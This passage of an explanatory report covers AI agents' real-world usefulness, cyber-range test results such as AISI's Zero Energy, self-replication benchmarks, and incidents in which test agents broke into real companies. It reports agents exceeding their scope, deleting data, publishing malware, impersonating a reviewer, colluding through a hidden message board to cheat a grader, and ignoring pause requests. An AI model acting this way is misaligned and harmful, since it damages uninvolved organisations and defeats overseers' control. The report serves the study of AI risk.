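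Some of the extra code may have been poor or unnecessary. This is plausible because maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. But good code could produce the same figures if something else caused the delay, such as security reviews or decisions about what to release. The gap between 180% and 30% shows that writing code is only part of making software, but it doesn't show whether agents could do the rest.

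Profit is an even less direct measure of an agent's work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before, although models had improved greatly since then. A company's profit also depends on its prices, its competitors and what it spends on AI. If an agent saves an accountant two hours a week and the accountant uses them to check other work more carefully, the company may be better run without making more profit.

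The US Census Bureau's survey measures only whether businesses use AI of any kind, so a business that uses a chatbot to polish its letters counts as a user even if it has no agents. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share of users at a quarter of all businesses, and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. All of them can buy the same models, so the difference in use must come from the work, the costs or the people in charge.

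### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known statistic about AI in companies is that 95% of pilot projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues for Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Fortune put the claim in a headline that August.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific business task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

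The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did run one, a quarter succeeded, so by the report's own figures about 75% of pilots failed.

Even the 5% figure is uncertain. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three companies, and one more success would have changed the headline figure. Respondents were recalling results that many of their companies had not measured. A pilot that was still running, or that saved time without a visible effect on profit, would not have counted as a success. The report also found much wider use of general-purpose AI tools. About 40% of organisations had deployed chatbots, and employees at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools for work.

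The report's explanation for the failures is more relevant here than its statistic. The report attributes them mainly to tools that don't remember feedback, adapt to their context or fit the way a company works. This agrees with the experiments on missing facts and hidden workflows. However, the explanation rests on interviews, and Project NANDA had an interest in that diagnosis because it works on agents with memory. The report also covered systems from the first half of 2025 and earlier, many of which were not agents.

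### Why low adoption says little about ability

Adoption can stay low for many reasons besides weak agents. A company may lack a suitable API, fear a lawsuit, or have signed a three-year contract for older software. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such organisational obstacles determine how quickly AI has an effect. Managers who found an agent useless in early 2025 may also not have tried one since, so today's adoption may reflect the ability of last year's models.

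Use of agents can lag far behind what they can do even where none of these obstacles is serious, as happened at OpenAI. Its staff had early access to the company's best agents, yet the median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and in October $2,400. Some of that rise reflects a switch to more expensive models. Someone surveying OpenAI in January would have found low adoption and could easily have concluded that the agents were not much use for research.

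Use can also fall because a model is too capable, so a drop in use doesn't necessarily show that a model is weak. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it tracked fell by 59.2%.

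High use is also a poor guide to what agents can accomplish. The Rundown AI reported that in October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. An agent that spends all night on a wrong idea raises that average as much as one that spends the night solving the problem.

Success rates on delegated work come closer to measuring ability, but people tend to delegate the tasks they expect agents to finish. A company could correct for this by giving agents a random sample of its tickets, including those staff would normally keep, and recording which ones the agents resolved without help. A person would have to approve any irreversible steps. If agents did nearly as well on the random tickets as on the delegated ones, the company's caution would be keeping the agents' share of the work low.

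## Tests of harmful autonomy in simulated company networks

A company can limit a weak or untrusted agent to small tasks, but it can't limit an intruder's agent this way, and messy software might or might not hold that agent back. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2026, OpenAI's strongest models took over a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run. However, no security team was defending the network, and defenders may be an intruder's main obstacle.

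### What friction means for an intruder

An intruder's agent can ignore many of the rules that slow an office agent, but it still faces some kinds of messiness in a different form, especially if it has to stay hidden. The table compares the laptop order with a quick break-in and with months of secret access.

| Kind of messiness | Laptop order | Quick break-in | Months of secret access |
|---|---|---|---|
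| Approvals | Three people have to approve the purchase | The agent needs access but nobody's consent | The agent's activity has to look as if someone approved it |
| Unwritten facts | The designer needs a graphics card | Few of them matter | The agent has to know what staff would find odd |
| Hidden workflows | A rule takes away the designer's secure phone | An alarm alerts the defenders | Any routine check could expose the agent |
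| Irreversible mistakes | The supplier engraves the wrong laptop | Defenders shut the agent out | One discovery can end the whole operation |
| Results that are hard to check | Nobody knows if the laptop is suitable until the designer uses it | The agent can test whether it has access | The agent can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed it |

Security software works much like a hidden workflow. An intruder that can't see how the software reacts might reach its target and still set off several alarms. Its position would resemble that of the agents without logs in World of Workflows, but this is only an analogy, since those agents were older and weren't attacking anything.

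Slow harm is closer to ordinary office work because it requires repeated reliability, so the friction that slows useful work should slow it too. To divert a company's payments for a year without anyone noticing, an agent would have to know which amounts look normal and who asks about unusual ones, and avoid mistakes month after month. If it had a 5% chance of discovery each week, it would have only about a 7% chance of going undiscovered for the year.

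### How much repeated attempts help

A quick break-in may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a 5% chance per attempt, fifty attempts succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

Detection, lockouts and defenders break the assumption of independence, because a failed attempt can make later ones harder or impossible. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of getting the agent shut out for good. If the intruder keeps trying until it either gets in or is out of the game, its chance of success is

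p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the agent shut out | Agent with a 5% success rate | Agent with a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (fifty attempts) | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% |

Even fairly inattentive defenders take away most of the advantage a weak agent gains by trying repeatedly, but they hinder a strong agent much less. In the formula, defenders react only to failed attempts. If they could also interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed, both agents would do worse.

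Attempts are also not independent if the agent keeps failing for the same reason, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks. An agent that always gets into one network in twenty and never into the rest has an average success rate of 5%, but fifty attempts on the same company are no better than one. If it tries fifty different companies, its chance of getting into at least one is still about 92%. Repetition therefore helps most when the intruder doesn't care which company it attacks.

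### How the simulated networks work

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organisation, has tested AI models since 2023. Some of its security tests are clean tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Others use cyber ranges, where the model has to plan a whole attack and recover when something fails.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build each range and arrange its weaknesses into a chain. The chain in The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with access to the network.

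AISI counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes within 100 million tokens, and how often it takes over the whole network. The step count gives partial credit, so an agent that completes 22 steps has not achieved the attacker's goal.

It is also hard to tell why an agent stops at a particular step. AISI points out that the agent may lack the security skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan. Only the second problem would also hurt an office agent.

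### Results before the hardest network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones in April 2026. The table adds the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Cooling Tower is a second range, focused on industrial control systems.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
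| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. That version didn't complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office technology, so its failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

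A success rate of 3 in 10 is poor for office work, but if the attempts were independent, an intruder who made five would have an 83% chance of at least one takeover. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so nothing in the tests made a second attempt harder than the first.

Claude Mythos Preview did better on clean tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's set, which would each take an expert 8 to 12 hours. But The Last Ones takes longer than any of them and requires an agent to move between machines, so the difference can't be attributed to messiness alone.

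Retries can also be very cheap. In July, AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Fifty runs with the DeepSeek model would cost about $60. But it didn't get as far in The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that was already behind the best of its time, and retrying helps little if an agent gets stuck at the same point every time.

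### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route of their own.

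AISI tested three OpenAI models, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

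GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network twelve times in a row, as reliably as a company would want an agent to place its orders, so the repeated-attempts argument hardly matters here. The twelve successes don't prove that it would always succeed, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would manage twelve in a row about 5% of the time, and they were all on the same network. Even so, it is far more reliable than an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts and has to keep trying.

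AISI also observed the models going beyond known methods by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This bears on the argument that agents do well only on problems that resemble their training. Zero Energy had no written list of steps, but it was easy to tell whether the models had reached the goal, which is not true of much office work.

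OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the change from no successes to success in every completed run took only a few months. The underlying improvement may have been more gradual, because a small gain in ability can get an agent past the one step that had always stopped it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to AISI.

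AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. Some news coverage compared the five months it took to design, build and secure Zero Energy with the five-hour run. As Thesis9 notes, this compares building a test with passing it. It would be better to compare the run with the time human attackers need.

### How the conditions affected the result

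AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users.

Safeguards offer less protection with open-weight models because users can remove them. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI warned that this lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models made from April onwards.

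A setup error also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that they can move through a company's network than that they can break into one. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start from inside the network. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

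Of the differences between the test and a real company, the lack of human defenders matters most. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given even a daytime-only security team time to notice something. The test didn't measure how noticeable the agents were, so there is no good value for q, the chance of being shut out, in the formula above.

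*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) puts a defending agent in the same network as the attacking one. The attacker knows little beyond the address of its entry point and has to discover the rest of the network. It would be particularly useful to run the same attacks with and without the defender, because the difference in success rates would measure the friction that defenders cause, much as switching logs on and off did for hidden workflows.

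Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to explore, or harder, because there are fewer ways in. A messy network may well help an intruder. A forgotten server or the account of someone who left years ago is a nuisance for an office agent but could give an attacker a way in. After the April tests, AISI advised companies to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs, much of which would make their networks less messy.

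The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy runs. AISI had routinely allowed it in earlier tests, until agents took malicious action on a real platform during one of them. Working offline may have made Zero Energy harder, since the models couldn't look anything up or download tools.

Agents also sometimes look for shortcuts that the people running a test didn't intend. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, but an agent that cheats could still be harmful. Although an office agent that gets around the rules has failed at its job, much of an intruder's work is finding unintended ways through a system.

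### Results from a second tester

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra failed more often in its tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on multi-step attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scenarios also test whether a model can adapt its plan and recover from failures.

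Another of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run but failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges here. Its success therefore depends heavily on the target. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are poor predictors of what will stop a model, as METR found when it made file names messier.

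The two sets of results bear on different parts of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second. GPT-6 Astra's failure on the Elite challenges is a reason for caution about the first.

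### Resources and copies

Besides the ability to attack a network, an agent that escaped its operators' control would need money or computing power to keep running, and somewhere to put a copy of itself. In spring 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a benchmark whose 20 groups of tasks separately test an agent's ability to obtain resources, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), start copies on other computers and keep them running.

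Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the original RepliBench study. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a low bar for reliability, because an agent can reach it by succeeding about 7% of the time if attempts are independent. But it is a reasonable bar for something that needs to happen only once.

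The models could rent computing power from cloud providers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble with the identity checks used by some providers and financial companies, and with setting up copies that would keep running for a long time. The study concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

Identity checks may remain an obstacle for longer than the difficulty of keeping a copy running. Keeping a copy running depends largely on technical skill and recovering from faults, and models have improved greatly at both since early 2025. Passing an identity check requires a legal identity, which an agent doesn't have and can't gain by programming better, and repeated failures may attract attention. However, a human accomplice could get the agent past the check, and the agent wouldn't face one with a provider that doesn't check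 its customers.

This makes identity checks one of the clearer cases of real-world friction that limits harm. They also slow useful work, since an office agent can't open a supplier account that requires a person's identity documents. But unlike a harmful agent, the office agent can ask a colleague to open it.

RepliBench's results predate GPT-6.2 Astra by about a year and a half, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Success on separate tasks also doesn't mean a model could complete the whole sequence, because errors compound.

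In the network tests, the researchers told the model to attack, so the results show its ability to attack, not whether it would do so without being told to. AISI has studied this too, and reported in September 2026 that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

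## Incidents in which agents acted in real systems

During security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. The companies' defences often failed to stop the agents. Some break-ins happened because an agent misunderstood where it was or what it was allowed to do, so messiness can lead to harm as well as limit it.

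### Claude outside the exercise

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop its released models from hacking.

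Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most damaging case. The evaluation's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It assumed that a company with the right name must be part of the exercise.

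Claude Mythos 5 faced more obstacles. It decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public package registry for the programming language Python. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, and the model tried and failed to get money to pay for one. It finally found another email provider. The model had settled on its plan within about 70 actions but published the package only around action 1,400. A routine registration process therefore delayed it for most of the session but did not stop it.

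PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that test new packages. The session timed out while Claude was preparing another package.

An unreleased research model couldn't reach its assigned target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company had no connection with the exercise. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

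Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for a security team to react, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. A hardened test network might have been more difficult for Claude than these companies' systems were. However, Anthropic found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the first three incidents.

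### Whether Claude misread its surroundings

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' behaviour. Claude had received a false statement about its environment and seemed to treat it as true. That would make the incidents a case of conflicting information, much as when an office agent follows an outdated policy.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

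The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then said the target might be real in about 88% of attempts, up from 11% without the signs, but it went ahead in about 45% of attempts with or without them. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of attempts.

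Misreading better explains Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model correctly identified its target as real but wrongly assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't. The agent handling the designer's laptop order makes a similar mistake when it replaces one missing fact with a convenient assumption.

Telling an agent once which systems are in scope may not be enough. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of attempts. When the model had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. A company that states a rule at the start of a long job can't assume the agent will still follow it hours later.

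The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model continued in most of the restarted runs. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test but not in the original incident.

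All of these explanations come from Anthropic's study of its own models. The researchers relied on edited transcripts and used language models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Google's and Meta's models

In May 2026, Irregular was testing Google's Gemini models. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the models reached the open web by mistake and entered three companies' systems, reportedly without taking any data.

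The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of how Gemini got into real systems in three cases. In one, it guessed passwords until it found one that worked. In the other two, messiness helped it get in, because it found credentials that someone had left in a public code repository.

Google said Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. If so, the attacks stopped because of the model's judgement rather than the companies' security. Google has published much less evidence than Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether Gemini would have stopped as reliably on another attempt.

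Meta's case also involved Irregular. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a security flaw in another company. Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that it was investigating and would issue a full retrospective. In its early statements, Meta did not say what happened inside the other company or what ended the intrusion.

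### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, escaped their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws, not through an accidental internet connection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

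OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and meant them to work alone, but some of the tasks were impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other notes in a shared software store, which became a message board OpenAI hadn't intended.

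The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They could have just submitted these answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found each one. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn more about this check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't have one, so the attack could not improve their scores.

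METR's list of messiness factors includes not knowing how graders will weigh different goals. In this incident, hundreds of agents attacked another company because they were wrong about a scoring rule. In an office test, an agent with that problem might only spend too long on the wrong part of a report.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

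### How the attack ended

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single program to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers or programs and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

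Poor coordination slowed the agents somewhat. They duplicated work, ignored each other's requests to pause and sometimes crashed their own runs. On 12 July, many runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so this case helps show what difference defenders make. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out serious warnings, detected the intrusion, and staff stopped the attack by removing the agents about two days after the agents' first commands there. By then the agents had already reached a great deal, and it is unclear how much further they would have gone if so many runs hadn't ended on their own.

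Safeguards on commercial AI models made it harder for Hugging Face to analyse the attack, which was carried out by agents running with reduced safeguards. The commercial models' safeguards blocked the company's requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the incident. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and investigators found that agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed security tests on 7 July, and the agents rebuilt their message board the next day.

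Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents might have been the attackers.

The main facts are well supported because the two companies' records match. OpenAI found credentials among the agents' files that Hugging Face had independently identified as stolen. The agents' motives are less certain. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. They had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The records contained far too much text to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Their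 investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### A campaign directed by people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a deliberate attack, unlike the testing incidents, in which the companies didn't intend the break-ins. According to Anthropic, the attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to infiltrate about thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases before Anthropic disrupted the campaign. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

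The attackers seem to have failed to get into most of the thirty targets, but it is hard to say why. Better security, mistakes by the model and a lack of persistence by the attackers could each explain this. Anthropic published no code samples or network records that would let other investigators check its account. A few successes may also be enough for a spy.

### When ordinary work goes wrong

Agents can also do damage without being told to attack. Bonifield (2026) reports an accident at Meta, where an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a reply without being asked to. Its advice was wrong, and the resulting mistake gave employees unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

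This is a small case of missing context. An expert in Meta's systems might have recognised that the advice was dangerous, but someone who needed help could easily have thought it authoritative. Barring such an agent from making changes itself would not have been complete protection, because people can act on what it writes.

A wrong action can do more lasting damage than wrong advice. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live records an application depends on. Deleting a test database only wastes some time, but the command may look the same in both cases. The software may not warn the agent about the difference, just as the software in World of Workflows gave no warning of side effects.

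OpenAI's technical report describes an accident that began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and couldn't open the files. An employee would probably have reported that the links didn't work, but the agent tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it. That note was the first entry on a message board of the kind agents later used to attack Hugging Face.

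Here a broken link led the agent to look for a way around the company's security, whereas in a typical office benchmark it would only have lowered the agent's score. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the impossible ExploitGym tasks, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had no working way to abandon its exercise. Messiness seems particularly dangerous when an agent is persistent, has powerful tools and has no accepted way to say that it can't finish. An option to stop and report the problem would help if training doesn't penalise agents for using it.

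Ordinary friction, such as later checks on a submitted form, does sometimes prevent harm. In October 2026, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. The form accepted the applications, but according to the newspaper's two sources, whom Willison quotes, every one was incomplete and the department processed none of them.

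### Why incidents can't give a rate

Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. This ratio is hard to interpret because Claude may never have looked for a connection in most of those runs. It also doesn't show how often Claude tried to enter a real system and failed.

Failed attempts usually go unreported because nobody has been harmed and often nobody has noticed, so incident reports alone don't show how often agents succeed. If ten successful break-ins were reported, they could have come from 20 attempts, which would suggest that real systems offer little resistance, or from 10,000, which would suggest that they stop almost everything.

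Successful break-ins can also remain hidden. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which the company found only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Google knew about Gemini's intrusions in July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. That month, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May.

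The known incidents aren't independent, because one company's configuration mistakes account for a large part of the list. That company, Irregular, ran the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, in Meta's and Google's, and in a separate OpenAI case in which a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. Most of the agents had also been told to hack something and had reduced safeguards, unlike an agent that processes expense claims.

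The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that such behaviour isn't confined to one developer, but nobody can estimate how likely it is without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how thoroughly each company searched for incidents.

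AISI came closer to a usable rate because it counted every attempt. In July 2026, it ran 122 attempts at two security challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the volunteer maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. Another person spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainers.

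As far as AISI knows, none of the 19 actions succeeded, and a person stopped the worst one. A list of only successful break-ins would have left out all of this.

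## How fast the gap is closing

Agents are improving very quickly on software tasks that a program can check. If they improve at the same rate in messy software, their performance there is about two years behind at most. Scores for using a computer through its screen fit that assumption, but scores on office work with many business rules have hardly changed since July 2026.

### METR's November update

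Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper. The longest horizon they report for a public model, 27 hours, comes from new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

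METR needed new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the old set with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Because so few tasks were still beyond the model, METR could estimate its time horizon only roughly, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

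The 12-hour horizon from February and the 27-hour horizon from November are probably not on the same scale. If they were, horizons would have taken seven or eight months to double, about twice as long as METR estimates. The new tasks may be harder than earlier tasks of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high.

METR also added open-ended tasks that don't give an agent quick, clear feedback. No model designed an evaluation that METR's staff would use, but models made some progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's attempts "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them, so the 3.6-month figure applies only to clean tasks.

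Large gains on clean tasks can carry over to one kind of paid work but not another. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, but Hong found that it still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

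### Why the growth rate is firmer than the horizons

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it is often an estimate or an average of a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's testers were systematically slower or faster than typical workers by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours.

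Errors like this affect the trend only if they vary with task length, as Witkin argues they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, a typical worker would take longer on those tasks than the recorded times, and horizons are growing faster than METR's graph shows.

METR's own check of its modelling choices, from March 2026, covered the older task set. The table combines its results with one from ErnestScribbler.

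| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
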